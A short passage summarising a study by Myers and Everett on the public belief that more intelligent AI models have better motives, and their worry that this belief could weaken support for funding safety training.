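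Myers and Everett describe the belief that intelligence brings good motives as an illusion, though the studies cannot show that it is false. They accept that the belief gives roughly the right answer today, because the most capable models have also had extensive training for good behaviour. They worry that people who credit the intelligence will see less need to fund the training, and that the belief will then stop giving even roughly the right answer. The danger ratings give some reason for hope, since people who expect more intelligent machines to be more dangerous may still want someone to make them safe.
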